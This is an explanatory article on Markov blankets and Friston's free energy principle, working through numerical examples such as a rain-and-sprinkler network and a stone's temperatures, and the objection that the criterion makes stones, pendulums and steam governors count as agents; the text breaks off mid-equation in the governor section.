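# Markov blankets, the free energy principle and the charge that they make everything an agent

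## What are Markov blankets and variational free energy?

The free energy principle is a mathematical framework in theoretical neuroscience and biology, developed mainly by Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London. It deals with things that stay distinct from their surroundings, such as a cell or a brain. In *Life as we know it*, Friston (2013) argued that a randomly fluctuating system with a certain kind of statistical boundary, a Markov blanket, will appear to model the world outside that boundary and to act on it in ways that keep the system intact. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) went further in *The Markov blankets of life*, saying that one can think of any system with a Markov blanket as a rudimentary "agent" gathering evidence for its own existence. Critics object that boundaries are everywhere in physics. If a boundary of this kind is enough, then stones,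 pendulums and particles are agents too, and the word no longer distinguishes anything of interest. Kirchhoff and colleagues themselves accept that their formulation covers coupled pendulums, and they ask whether that leaves it with nothing to explain about autonomy. The strength of the objection depends on what a Markov blanket is and what "free energy" measures, and both terms are somewhat misleading.

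### Conditional independence and Pearl's blanket

A Markov blanket is a fact about information. Two variables are independent if learning the value of one is no help in guessing the other. They are conditionally independent, given a third, if this holds once one knows the third. Pearl, Geiger and Verma (1989), in *Conditional Independence and Its Representations*, give the exact condition. X and Y are conditionally independent given Z when

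P(x, y | z) = P(x | z) · P(y | z)

for all values x, y and z such that z has a probability above zero. Rain and lawn sprinklers are an example. Over a whole year the two vary together, because both depend on the season. Within a single season the link may vanish, and whether the sprinkler is on then carries no news about the rain.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the Markov blanket in 1988, as Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, in *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets*, recount. He meant it for Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that show how the variables in a probabilistic model depend on one another. Each variable is a node, arrows run from a variable to the ones it directly influences, and no route along the arrows ever leads back to its starting point. Mathematicians call such a diagram a directed acyclic graph. Pearl (2014), in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal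 Reasoning*, uses this one, in which every arrow points down the page:

```
            season
           /      \
        rain    sprinkler
           \      /
         wet pavement
              |
       slippery pavement
```

The Markov blanket of a node consists of its parents (the nodes with arrows into it), its children (the nodes its arrows reach) and the other parents of those children. For rain, these are the season, the wet pavement and the sprinkler. Anyone who knows these three learns nothing more about the rain by finding out whether the pavement is slippery. This saves a lot of work in a large network. Bruineberg and colleagues draw one with twenty variables in which six are enough to shield a chosen node from all the rest.

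The sprinkler belongs in that list, even though it has no influence on the rain, because learning about a common effect makes its causes dependent. Suppose that in a given season rain has a probability of 0.3 on any day and the sprinkler, independently, has a probability of 0.2 of being on. A running sprinkler always wets the pavement. Without it, rain wets the pavement with probability 0.875, and if there is neither, the pavement stays dry. Seeing wet pavement raises the probability of rain from 0.3 to about 0.66. If we then learn that the sprinkler was on, that already explains the water, and the probability of rain falls back to 0.3. If we learn instead that it was off, only rain could have wet the pavement, and the probability rises to 1. The sprinkler therefore gives a lot of information about rain once we know the pavement is wet, though it gave none before. This is why the season and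 the wet pavement alone would not be a blanket for rain. Learning that the pavement is slippery has a similar effect, because slipperiness is evidence of wetness.

This definition applies to a list of variables and a probability distribution over them, and it doesn't require a membrane, a surface or even a location in space. A different list can yield a different blanket. Bruineberg and colleagues call this kind of blanket, which is a property of a statistical model, a "Pearl blanket" to distinguish it from a "Friston blanket", which is a real boundary in the world.

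When the variables follow a joint Gaussian distribution (the bell curve, extended to several dimensions), there is a quick test. Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes*, show that a blanket separates two groups of variables exactly when the entries linking those groups in the inverse of the covariance matrix are all zero. Their example has one external variable, one blanket variable and one internal variable, in that order, and its inverse covariance matrix is

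```
        2   1   0
        1   2   1
        0   1   2
```

The zeros in the corners of the matrix represent the blanket. They mean that the external and internal variables are uncorrelated when the blanket variable is held fixed. When it is not, the two are correlated. Inverting the matrix gives a covariance of 0.25 between them and a variance of 0.75 for each, so their correlation is one third. A system with a Markov blanket can therefore exchange a great deal of information with its surroundings, as long as the blanket carries whatever information the two share.

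### Surprise and variational free energy

In this literature, the surprise of an observed state is the negative logarithm of its probability, −ln p, and doesn't require anyone to feel surprised. An event that is certain to happen has a surprise of zero, and rarer events have higher surprise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Surprise can be calculated in the rain example without including the sprinkler explicitly. Rain has a prior probability of 0.3. The ground is wet with probability 0.9 after rain and 0.2 otherwise, as the sprinkler figures above imply. The total probability of wet ground is therefore 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, and its surprise is −ln 0.41, or about 0.892 nats. Dry ground has a probability of 0.59 and a surprise of about 0.528 nats.

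Bayes' theorem gives the probability of rain given wet ground, the posterior, as 0.27 / 0.41, or about 0.659. The denominator is easy here because there are only two cases to add up. In a model with many hidden variables the sum or integral runs over every combination of them, and computing it exactly is seldom practical. Variational inference gets round this by turning the problem into a search. One starts with a trial belief q about the hidden causes and adjusts it until it comes as close as possible to the posterior. The quantity to minimise is variational free energy. Writing s for what one observes and η for the hidden cause,

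F = −ln p(s) + D[ q(η) ‖ p(η | s) ]

The first term is surprise. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so free energy is never less than surprise.

Someone who sees wet ground and gives rain a probability of 0.5 has a belief some way short of the posterior. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.659) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.341), about 0.053, and the free energy is about 0.945. Other beliefs do better or worse:

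| Belief that it rained | Divergence from the posterior | Free energy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (the prior) | 0.267 | 1.158 |
| 0.5 | 0.053 | 0.945 |
| 0.659 (the posterior) | 0 | 0.892 |
| 0.9 | 0.158 | 1.050 |

This may look circular, since the formula contains the very posterior that one cannot compute. Rearranging the terms removes the difficulty:

F = E_q[ −ln p(η, s) ] − H[q]

Here E_q is an average weighted by the trial belief, and H[q] is the entropy of that belief, a measure of how uncertain it is. For a belief of 0.5, the first term is the average of −ln 0.27 and −ln 0.14, which is 1.638. The entropy is 0.693, and the difference is 0.945 again. The calculation uses neither the posterior nor the total probability of wet ground. Machine learning engineers use the same quantity with its sign reversed and call it the "evidence lower bound".

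Active inference, which describes perception and action as a single process, lowers free energy in two ways. According to Kirchhoff and colleagues, changing the internal states, which stand in for the belief, can only shrink the divergence, and this corresponds to perception. They write that changing the active states can only change the surprise, and this corresponds to action. The claim about action is a simplification, because action can also change the divergence. Suppose the belief in rain sits at the posterior, 0.659, and someone makes the ground dry. Surprise drops from 0.892 to 0.528. But the posterior for rain given dry ground is only about 0.05, so the old belief is now badly wrong, and free energy rises to about 1.87 until the belief changes too. Action reliably lowers free energy only if the belief changes with it, or if the belief already favoured the state that the action brings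 about.

Surprise is linked to survival through its long-run average, which is the entropy of the system's states. If that average is low, the system spends its time in a small set of likely states and does not drift through all the states physically open to it. Because free energy is never below surprise, Friston argues that keeping free energy low also limits how far a system's states can disperse. Papers differ on which states count as observed. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) uses the surprise of the blanket alone, whereas *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) uses the surprise of the blanket and internal states together.

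Variational free energy measures how well a belief fits an observation, whereas thermodynamic free energy measures how much of a physical system's energy is available to do work. The entropy in the formula for variational free energy is the entropy of a belief about external states. It can rise while the entropy of the system's internal states falls.

### Noisy dynamics and the steady state

The probabilities in the rain example came from a table of assumptions. The free energy principle takes its probabilities from the way a physical system moves. Friston and colleagues begin with an equation that is common in physics:

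dx/dt = f(x) + ω

Here x is all the variables describing the thing of interest and its surroundings. The flow f(x) is the average rate of change at each point, and ω is random fluctuations, usually Gaussian noise that is independent of its past values. The strength of the noise is given by Γ, and its covariance is 2Γ.

Noise makes the exact path of such a system unpredictable, but we can still calculate how the probabilities of its states change. If a million copies of the system were released from the same starting point, they would spread out into a cloud, and the Fokker–Planck equation describes how the density of that cloud changes. In some systems the cloud settles into a fixed shape, called the steady-state density. Individual copies keep moving inside it, but as many enter each region as leave it. A system without a steady-state density has no characteristic states to return to, so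 the theory in this form doesn't apply to it. Friston's 2013 argument also assumed ergodicity, meaning that the share of time one copy spends in a state over the long run equals the probability of finding it there. Da Costa and colleagues don't need that assumption, and their version also allows for dynamics without noise.

Once there is a steady-state density p(x), every state has a surprise, −ln p(x), and "surprising" comes to mean "rarely visited". The flow then splits into two parts. In the simplest case, where the matrices Q and Γ are the same everywhere,

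f(x) = −Γ ∇ℑ(x) + Q ∇ℑ(x), with ℑ(x) = −ln p(x)

∇ℑ is the gradient of surprise, which points in the direction where surprise rises fastest. The first term is the dissipative flow, which moves the system towards less surprising, more probable states and offsets the scattering caused by noise. The second term is the solenoidal flow. Q is antisymmetric (flipping it across its diagonal reverses every sign), so this flow is always at right angles to the gradient and circulates along lines of equal probability. Friston compares the combination of the two flows to walking up a winding mountain path. If Q varies between states, the equation needs a correction term.

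A system of two variables shows what each part does. Let Γ be 1 for both variables, and let the flow be

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + c·x₂ + noise
dx₂/dt = −x₂ − c·x₁ + noise

The terms −x₁ and −x₂ pull the system back to the centre, and the terms with c make it circulate. The steady-state density is the same for every value of c, a round Gaussian with a variance of 1 in every direction. A snapshot of the cloud therefore can't show whether its members are circulating quickly, slowly or not at all, but a film can. If c is zero, the film looks statistically the same forwards and backwards, a condition that physicists call detailed balance and associate with equilibrium. If c has any other value, playing the film backwards reverses the direction of rotation, and the system is in a nonequilibrium steady state. *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* explicitly applies the principle to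 any "thing" that attains such a state. Living things are out of equilibrium in this sense. Heartbeats and other biological rhythms are circulations, and Aguilera and colleagues count them among the reasons a theory of life cannot leave out solenoidal flow.

### The four groups of states

Finally, Friston divides the variables into internal states, external states and a blanket between the two, and divides the blanket into sensory and active states. In a single cell, the internal states are those of the cell's interior, the sensory states belong to the surface membrane, the active states belong to structures such as the actin filaments beneath it, and everything else is external. For a nervous system, the sensory states belong to the sense organs and the active states to the muscles. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*, a 2021 paper, describes a loop of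 influence that runs from the outside to the sensory states, on to the internal states, then to the active states and back to the outside.

The loop is only the main route. What defines the partition is a set of prohibitions, which *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) lists. Internal and external states have no direct influence on each other in either direction, external states have none on active states, and internal states have none on sensory states. All the other influences may occur:

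| Direct influence from | on external | on sensory | on active | on internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| external | yes | yes | no | no |
| sensory | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| active | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| internal | no | no | yes | yes |

The table stays the same if "internal" is swapped with "external" and "sensory" with "active", so by these rules alone, a cell's surroundings could be called the inside just as well as the cell could. The labels suggest an organism looking out at its environment. Friston and colleagues note that the names come from a literature about living things that sense and act. They call the internal states and the blanket together a "particle", whatever its size.

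Researchers apply the scheme at many scales. Kirchhoff and colleagues describe organisms as blankets within blankets, from the parts of a cell up to the whole body and some of its local environment. *A Bayesian framework for happiness, health, and psychological well-being* (2026) keeps that picture and stresses that a blanket need not coincide with any one biological membrane. Not everything with a visible outline has a Markov blanket. Friston's counterexample is a candle flame, because gas streaming off its surface destroys any pattern of interaction among the molecules almost at once.

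The table of influences is easily confused with the Markov blanket. The table describes mechanism by showing which variables appear in which equation of motion. A Markov blanket is a statistical condition, which holds if inside and outside are no longer correlated once one knows the present state of what lies between them. In Pearl's acyclic graphs, one can read this condition off the arrows. The four-way partition contains loops, so that rule can fail. A fluctuation in the blanket a moment ago may have left traces both inside and outside, but may no longer show in the blanket's present state. The two sides then remain correlated even when that state is known exactly, although neither acts directly on the other.

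Aguilera and colleagues therefore treat the missing influences and the Markov blanket as two separate conditions, neither of which guarantees the other. Heins and Da Costa (2022) defend the principle in their reply, *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, but agree that missing influences are not enough to produce a blanket in general. They show that, for Gaussian steady states, missing influences do produce a blanket if the noise is independent for each variable and solenoidal flow does not couple one of the four groups to another. Friston's derivation starts from the blanket to describe the internal states as inferring the external ones, so it requires the statistical condition, and missing influences alone are not enough.

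## How does the argument get from a boundary to inference?

A Markov blanket is only a pattern of independence, and its definition doesn't mention beliefs or purposes. To get to those, Friston combines the blanket with a steady state. Together they determine how a system's internal and active states move on average, which can also be described in terms of Bayesian statistics. He published the argument in 2013 as a "heuristic proof", and he and his colleagues have rebuilt it several times since. The later versions are more careful, but the 2013 version shows most clearly where the idea comes from.

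### The 2013 argument

The argument starts with a large system whose parts influence each other only at short range. Parts that are far apart can then affect each other only through the parts between them. Friston takes these intervening parts to form a Markov blanket, giving the membrane of a cell as an example, and concludes that blankets are almost inevitable wherever interactions are local. This is the weakest step, because a lack of direct influence between parts does not guarantee a blanket, as Heins and Da Costa later agreed. The steps after it need a blanket and the lack of direct influence that goes with it, but these don't have to come from short-range forces.

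As described earlier, once a system has settled into a steady state, every state moves on average towards greater probability, apart from the part of the flow that circulates. By the rules of the partition, the flow of internal and active states doesn't depend on the external states, yet on average it moves them towards greater probability of the whole configuration, external states included. Friston noticed this oddity and remarked that both groups seem to "know where they are" in relation to the outside.

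He resolved the puzzle by averaging. Let η be the external states, μ the internal states, and π everything on the system's own side, meaning the internal, sensory and active states together. Leaving solenoidal flow aside, the flow of the internal states is

f_μ(π) = Γ ∇_μ ln p(η, π)

The external states appear on the right but not on the left. The right-hand side must therefore have the same value for every η, and averaging it over η changes nothing. Suppose we weight the average by p(η | π), the posterior probability of each external state given everything on the system's side. We can also split ln p(η, π) into ln p(π) and ln p(η | π). The second part drops out of the average, because posterior probabilities always add up to one, so a rise for some external states comes with an equal fall for others. That leaves

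f_μ(π) = Γ ∇_μ ln p(π)

The same reasoning applies to the active states. Like the internal states, they move in the direction that increases p(π), the probability of the system's own states, and this motion doesn't depend directly on the external states. The external states still matter because p(π) is the joint probability summed over all of them, so its slopes reflect how the system and the outside vary together.

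Bayesian inference enters with what Friston calls the free energy lemma. He introduces a probability distribution q over the external states and lets the internal states set its parameters, much as the height of a column of mercury can stand for a temperature. Each internal state then corresponds to some belief about the outside. The free energy of that belief is

F = −ln p(π) + D[ q_μ(η) ‖ p(η | π) ]

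According to the lemma, internal and active states flow down the gradient of F. We already know that they flow down the gradient of the first term, which is the surprise of the system's own states. The two descriptions can agree only if the second term, the divergence, has zero gradient. Friston concludes that the divergence must be at its minimum of zero, which makes q equal to the posterior. That doesn't follow, because a quantity can have zero gradient without being zero, and the equality is derived differently in later versions. His own reading of the result is conditional. If one interprets the internal states as encoding beliefs about external states, then one can describe their motion as a descent on free energy, and they "will appear to have solved the problem of Bayesian inference".

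The last step concerns self-preservation. Low free energy limits how far a system's states can disperse, so active states that keep it low will appear to hold the system together. Friston identifies this with homoeostasis, the regulation of an organism's internal conditions, and with a simple form of autopoiesis, the biological term for a system's production and maintenance of itself. He also connects it with the good regulator theorem from cybernetics, which says that every good regulator of an environment is a model of that environment. He supports the argument with a simulation of a "primordial soup" of interacting particles.

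### From "must" to "will appear to"

For years before 2013, Friston had defended the free energy principle with an argument that ran in the opposite direction. Random fluctuations tend to scatter a system over more and more states. An organism has to resist this and keep its sensory states within bounds. If a system did not minimise free energy, nothing would limit the entropy of its sensory states, and it could not persist. Biological systems do persist, so they must minimise free energy.

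In the 2013 paper, Friston called this argument "somewhat tautological" and reversed it, claiming that "any system that exists will appear to minimize free energy". The older argument described a task that a system could fail at, and failure meant death. In the newer one, no system that satisfies the conditions can fail, because its own steady state determines what counts as surprising. The proof has the advantage of no longer assuming anything about survival, natural selection or purpose, but this also means its conclusion isn't specific to living things.

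Friston and colleagues later explained the reversal by saying that many biological theories address what things must do in order to exist, while the free energy principle addresses what things must do if they exist. They call the principle "(almost) tautological" and compare it to the principle of least action in physics. Nobody can learn to throw a ball from the principle of least action, but one can use it to compute a ball's path given the details of the throw. They say that the free energy principle, as a piece of mathematics, likewise can't be falsified, and that a researcher makes a falsifiable claim by proposing a particular generative model for a particular creature, which is a probabilistic account of how external states give rise to what the creature senses. If they are right, finding a stone that satisfies the conditions would not refute the principle. A critic would have to argue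 that the conditions rarely hold, or that the description adds little when they do.

### What the later versions require

In his 2019 monograph, *A free energy principle for a particular physics*, Friston offers two ways of getting from surprise to free energy. One is to define the belief q as the exact posterior. The divergence between them is then zero by definition, so free energy equals surprise. Friston grants that one could read this as a mathematical "sleight of hand". The definition lets him treat internal and active states alike, but it adds no information about how they behave.

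The other way requires more of the system. For every state of the blanket there is a most likely internal state and a most likely external state. If a function maps the most likely internal state to the most likely external state, the internal state carries an estimate of the external one. Friston adds the Laplace assumption, which treats the relevant distributions as approximately Gaussian, so an estimate and a spread are enough to specify a belief. Da Costa and colleagues worked out the exactly Gaussian case in 2021. They used expected states in place of most likely ones, which are the same for a Gaussian, and proved when the function exists. Their version has three separate requirements.

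All the probabilities in the argument come from one distribution, the **steady-state density**. The prior is how often the external states take each value over the long run, and the posterior is how often they do so when the blanket is in a given state. A system that never settles down has no fixed posterior of this kind for its internal states to match. Da Costa and colleagues otherwise assume little about the dynamics, which may be highly nonlinear as long as the density stays the same.

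The argument also requires a Markov blanket in the steady-state density. The posterior over external states then depends on the blanket state b alone: p(η | b, μ) = p(η | b). The expected internal state also depends on b alone, so it may be able to track the posterior. Da Costa and colleagues need the blanket only in this statistical sense, and they show that one can exist even where internal and external states influence each other directly. Their example has the same inverse covariance matrix as the three-variable system in the previous section, but adds a solenoidal flow linking the internal and external variables. The external variable then enters the internal variable's equation of motion with a coefficient of 2, and the internal variable enters the external one's with a coefficient of −2. This leaves the steady-state density unchanged, so the blanket remains. Friston's 2013 argument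 would not apply to this system, because it relied on internal states whose flow doesn't depend on external states.

A **synchronisation map** is a function that takes the expected internal state, given the blanket, to the expected external state. It exists exactly when any two blanket states that share an expected internal state also share an expected external state. Da Costa and colleagues give the example of vision. The nerves behind the retina compress its signal, so many different retinal images lead to the same activity in the visual cortex. The map exists only if images that lead to the same activity also go with the same expected scene; otherwise the cortex has lost a distinction it would need. If there are at least as many internal variables as blanket variables, and one picks the couplings between them at random, the map exists with probability 1.

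Da Costa and colleagues checked the last condition numerically. They drew a million samples from a Gaussian distribution with a Markov blanket, sorted them into bins by blanket state and averaged the internal and external states within each bin. The map correctly predicted the external averages from the internal ones when the condition held, but not when it failed. This confirms the algebra but isn't evidence about organisms. To get that evidence, they say, researchers would have to record an organism's internal states, its surroundings and the interface between them, test for conditional independence, and then test for the map. They called accounting for such real data "an outstanding challenge".

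### An illustration: the temperature of a stone

A stone can meet all three requirements. This example uses illustrative numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. The variables are the temperatures of the surrounding air, the stone's surface and its core, each measured in degrees above or below its long-run average. The surface temperature b has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Given b, the air and core temperatures are independent, with means of b and b/2 respectively and a variance of 1 each.

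Over the long run the air has a variance of 2, the core has a variance of 1.25, and the covariance between them is 0.5. Their correlation is therefore 0.5 / √(2 × 1.25), or about 0.32. Once we know the surface temperature, the correlation disappears, so the surface is a Markov blanket. The inverse covariance matrix, with the variables in the order air, surface, core, has the zeros that this requires:

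```
        1     −1       0
       −1    2.25    −0.5
        0    −0.5      1
```

Suppose the surface is 2 degrees above its average. The air is then expected to be 2 degrees above its average, and the core 1 degree above its own. Whatever the surface temperature, the expected deviation of the air is twice that of the core, so the synchronisation map is multiplication by two.

To turn this into a belief, we follow Da Costa and colleagues and let each core temperature stand for a Gaussian distribution over the air temperature. The Gaussian's mean is twice the core temperature, and its variance is 1, the same as the true posterior's. When the core is at its expected value of 1, it stands for a Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 1, which is exactly the distribution of the air temperature given the surface temperature. In the theory's terms, the expected core temperature parameterises the exact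 posterior over the air temperature.

Other core temperatures stand for worse beliefs, and their free energy is higher. With the surface still at 2 degrees, the figures in nats are:

| Core temperature | Mean air temperature it stands for | Divergence from the posterior | Surprise of surface and core | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 4.34 | 6.34 |
| 1 (expected) | 2 | 0 | 3.84 | 3.84 |
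| 1.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 3.96 | 4.46 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4.34 | 6.34 |

The divergence here is half the squared gap between the air temperature that the core stands for and the one that the surface implies. Neuroscientists call such a gap a prediction error and weight it by precision, the inverse of the variance, which is 1 here. Da Costa and colleagues point out that the formula has the same form as the one in predictive coding, a theory in which the brain works by reducing these errors.

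The stone's movement fits the description too. If all three temperatures fluctuate with independent noise of the same strength (Γ = 1) and there is no solenoidal flow, the steady-state density determines the flow of the core:

dμ/dt = −(μ − b/2) + noise

The core's temperature drifts towards half the surface temperature, as one might expect of a rock that exchanges heat with its surface. The air temperature doesn't appear in the equation, but the slope of free energy with respect to μ is 5(μ − b/2), so the drift is also gradient descent on free energy, with μ changing at a fifth of the slope. The equation can be described as heat conduction or as belief updating, and both descriptions make the same predictions about the core.

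The stone's estimate of the air temperature is perfect on average but poor on any one occasion. The actual core temperature typically differs from its expected value by about 1 degree, and doubling it to get the estimate makes the error 2 degrees. The belief represented by the actual core temperature diverges from the posterior by an average of 2 nats. Ignoring the stone and always using the long-run distribution of air temperatures would do better, with an average divergence of about 0.65 nats. The best guess of the air temperature from a single core reading is 0.4 times that reading, not twice it. The exact posterior corresponds to the core's average temperature over many occasions when the surface temperature is the same. Da Costa and colleagues state that their result is about expected internal states, and Aguilera and colleagues dispute how much such averages can reveal about what an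 individual system does.

The synchronisation map can also fail, even after small changes to the stone. If insulation separated the core from the surface, the expected core temperature would be 0 whatever the surface did, and no function could recover the air temperature from it. The map would also fail if the blanket consisted of two temperatures, one for the top of the stone and one for the underside, and the expected core temperature depended on their sum while the expected air temperature depended only on the top. A stone with its top at 2 and its underside at 0 would then have the same expected core temperature as one with its top at 0 and its underside at 2, although the expected air temperatures would differ. Both altered stones can still have a steady state and a Markov blanket, but their expected core temperatures don't distinguish between surface states that correspond to different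 expected air temperatures.

In the original example, the air "infers" the core just as the core "infers" the air. The expected core temperature is half the expected air temperature, so the air's expected state parameterises an exact posterior over the inside of the stone. Friston and colleagues accept this symmetry in general and regard it as a form of synchronisation, in which each side tracks the other. The derivation, like the table of influences, therefore gives no reason to call one side the agent and the other its environment.

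### What active states add

The stone in this example has no active states, because the air acts directly on its surface and external states cannot act directly on active states. The example therefore covers only the half of active inference that corresponds to perception.

Da Costa and colleagues divide the blanket into sensory and active states. They show that, for any sensory state, the expected active and internal states minimise free energy. In the Gaussian case, this means keeping the sensory, active and internal states close to their long-run averages, with departures weighted by the inverse covariance matrix. Similarly, a heating controller acts to keep the penalty for departing from its set-point low. With some further assumptions, Da Costa and colleagues obtain an analogue of PID control, which responds to the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. They say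 that more than 90 per cent of engineered controllers use PID control or a version of it without the rate of change.

They also simulated a system with two external, one sensory, one active and two internal variables, starting from a very improbable sensory state. As the system returned to its usual range, the active variable rose when the sensory one fell and fell when it rose, so it seemed to compensate for the disturbance. They trace this pattern to solenoidal flow. Averaged over many runs, the free energy fell overall but sometimes rose for a while, because solenoidal flow can briefly increase it.

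In this account the set-point is the system's own long-run average, and Da Costa and colleagues interpret the steady state as the agent's "preferences or goal". This is natural for an animal that keeps its body near 37 degrees, but the same interpretation would give a goal to anything with a steady state and active states, because it equates what a system prefers with what is usual for it. The simulation doesn't separate the usual from the preferred either, since a system with a stable steady state will return to it after a disturbance whether or not it contains anything we would ordinarily call a controller.

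Friston and colleagues also require that the internal states and the active states each outnumber the sensory states. They say that this limits the straightforward use of the principle to "large particles with a nontrivial internal dynamics". The three-variable stone fails both requirements. A real stone has an enormous number of internal variables, so the first requirement would not rule it out. Whether the second does depends on how many active states the stone has, if any.

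### Where the interpretation comes in

The word "appear" has stayed in the argument since 2013, and its defenders have been fairly open about why. In the 2019 monograph, Friston asks whether his result turns every random dynamical system with a Markov blanket into a little statistician, and answers that there is a difference. A statistician chooses a generative model, decides what form her beliefs will take, fits them to data and may compare rival models. The internal states do none of this. The steady-state density serves as the generative model, but the internal states do not represent it. It is always the correct model, because it consists of the system's own statistics. In the stone, the core temperature supplies one number. To read a belief off it, someone would already have to know that the number should be doubled and that the variance is 1, which are facts about the long-run behaviour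 of the stone and the air together.

Friston and colleagues identify a further mismatch between their result and ordinary variational inference. A statistician who fits a belief to fixed data can lower free energy only by reducing the divergence. Friston and colleagues stipulate in their derivation that the divergence is zero, so all of the change in free energy comes from surprise. They ask whether it is reasonable to call this process inference, or whether the word is "just teleological window-dressing". They respond by reformulating the argument in terms of paths, where they find a closer match with Bayesian filtering, a standard engineering method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements.

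In *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, de Vries (2026) makes much the same distinction while recommending active inference for designing agents, mainly robots. He assumes noisy dynamics, a steady state and a Markov blanket, and derives that internal and active states tend to move towards lower surprise. Treating the internal states as parameters of a belief is a further step, which he says "is not forced by the dynamics themselves". There is more than one way to take this step, and the designer of an artificial agent chooses among them. A defender of the principle can reply that natural systems leave less room for choice, because their own statistics fix the synchronisation map. In the stone, doubling is the only function that takes every expected core temperature to the right expected air temperature. This is the best reason to think that the internal states carry information about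 the outside independently of anyone's interpretation, but it doesn't settle whether carrying information in this sense is enough for having a belief.

Recent statements of the principle keep the cautious wording and use the word "agent" broadly. *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?* (Fields, Albarracin and colleagues, 2025), a paper on consciousness that Friston co-wrote, describes the principle as a dictionary for translating descriptions of physical behaviour into the language of approximate Bayesian inference. Things with Markov blankets, they write, "look as if" they encode and update beliefs about other things. Under the principle, they say, any system counts as an agent if it changes its behaviour in response to its environment and changes that environment by acting on it. A system's degree of agency then depends on how much its model can represent and how far it extends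 in time. Fields and colleagues acknowledge that this view of physical systems may seem counter-intuitive.

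## Does the criterion make stones and pendulums agents?

If a system counts as an agent whenever it responds to its surroundings and changes them in turn, a great many things are agents. The overbreadth charge turns this observation into an argument against the blanket criterion:

1. Anything that lasts as a distinct thing, such as a stone or a pendulum, has a Markov blanket.
2. One can describe anything with a Markov blanket as performing active inference.
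3. Anything that one can describe in this way is an agent.
4. So stones and pendulums are agents.
5. But stones and pendulums are not agents, at least in any sense that helps to explain what living things do.

The last two lines contradict each other, so anyone who accepts the last one has to reject something above it. Aguilera and colleagues use mathematical arguments to challenge the step from having a blanket to performing inference. Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, agree that the description fits almost anything, but deny that this shows what the thing is. Kirchhoff and colleagues agree that pendulums perform active inference, but argue that this kind is too simple for autonomy. Fields, Friston and colleagues (2021), in *A free energy principle for generic quantum systems*, accept most of the argument and give up the sharp line between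 agents and objects that the objection relies on.

### Where the premises come from

Defenders of the principle supply most of the premises themselves. Palacios, Razi and colleagues (2020), in *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation*, write that with a Markov blanket one can mark off any structure at all from its surroundings. They describe two cases where this fails. If every state influences every other, nothing marks off one group from the rest. If two groups are too far apart to interact, they are separate, but neither is open to the other as an organism is open to its environment. A stone on a beach lies somewhere between these extremes, like nearly everything else. (Limited interaction alone still doesn't guarantee a blanket.)

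In his 2013 paper, Friston listed four marks of biological self-organisation: a stable long-run distribution of states, a Markov blanket, active inference and self-maintenance. He said that they apply to "(almost) all ergodic systems encountered in the real world". He added that there are probably uncountably many Markov blankets in the universe, and asked whether this means there is "lifelike behaviour everywhere".

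Friston's simulated "primordial soup" shows how little a system may need to count as "lifelike". Its 128 particles exerted short-range forces, attracting each other when their electrochemical states matched and repelling each other otherwise. Once the soup had settled, Friston picked out a cluster of internal particles and the blanket around it. He then stopped the internal, sensory or active particles from influencing their neighbours' electrochemical states. Each time, the cluster lost its structure within 512 simulated seconds, which he took as a sign that it had been maintaining itself. But the attraction between the particles depended on those states, so his intervention weakened what held the cluster together, much as dissolving the cement between its grains makes sandstone fall apart.

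The claim about agency comes from Kirchhoff and colleagues' sentence about the rudimentary "agent". They put the word in quotation marks and add that one can regard the internal states of such a system as autonomous "in some sense". Later in the paper they warn against concluding that every system with a blanket is autonomous. Critics who quote the sentence alone make the position look cruder than it is, but the warning means Kirchhoff and colleagues must explain what else autonomy requires.

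### Two clocks on a beam

Kirchhoff and colleagues use two coupled pendulum clocks as their example of a system that isn't autonomous. Christiaan Huygens noticed in the seventeenth century that two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam fall into step, because each clock moves the beam slightly and the beam passes the movement on to the other. They treat one pendulum as the internal states, the other as the external states and the beam as the blanket. They associate active states with position and sensory states with velocity, and admit that they are using both terms extremely broadly.

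They call this inference because the two pendulums have high mutual information, a quantity that is zero when two variables are independent and grows with the dependence between them. Someone who knew the state of one pendulum could work out the state of the other, so they say the pendulums are "effectively obliged to actively infer each other". For two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, mutual information is −½ ln(1 − ρ²). A correlation of 0.99 gives about 1.96 nats, and the correlation of 0.32 between the core of the stone in the earlier example and the air around it gives about 0.05. By this measure, the stone differs from the pendulums only in degree. But two thermometers on opposite walls of a room also have high mutual information. It measures how much someone could work out about one object from the state of the other, and doesn't show that either object works anything out.

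It is also doubtful whether the beam is a Markov blanket. Huygens's clocks swung in opposite directions, so their pushes on the beam nearly cancelled out and the beam hardly moved. Someone who knew only that the beam was at rest could tell almost nothing about where either pendulum was, but on seeing one pendulum could work out the position of the other. The two are therefore strongly dependent even given the present state of the beam, which a Markov blanket rules out. This may take the clocks off the list of unwanted agents, but only because the standard illustration of simple active inference lacks the boundary that the theory requires.

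### A steam governor that performs active inference

The Watt governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. Gears connect the engine's flywheel to an upright spindle that carries two heavy balls on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards, the arms rise, and a linkage starts to close the steam valve. The engine then slows down, the arms sink and the valve opens again. In the 1990s the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor to argue that a system can behave intelligently without representing anything. The governor has no part that measures the speed, compares it with a target and calculates a correction.

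Baltieri and colleagues chose it for that reason. Let ψ be the angle of the arms and ω the speed of the flywheel. The flywheel obeys

I · dω/dt = k cos ψ − G

where I is its moment of inertia, G is the load on the engine, and k relates the height of the balls to the engine's torque. At some angle ψ₀ the torque exactly balances the load. Close to that angle, the equation becomes

dω/dt = −(k/I) sin ψ₀ · (ψ − ψ₀)

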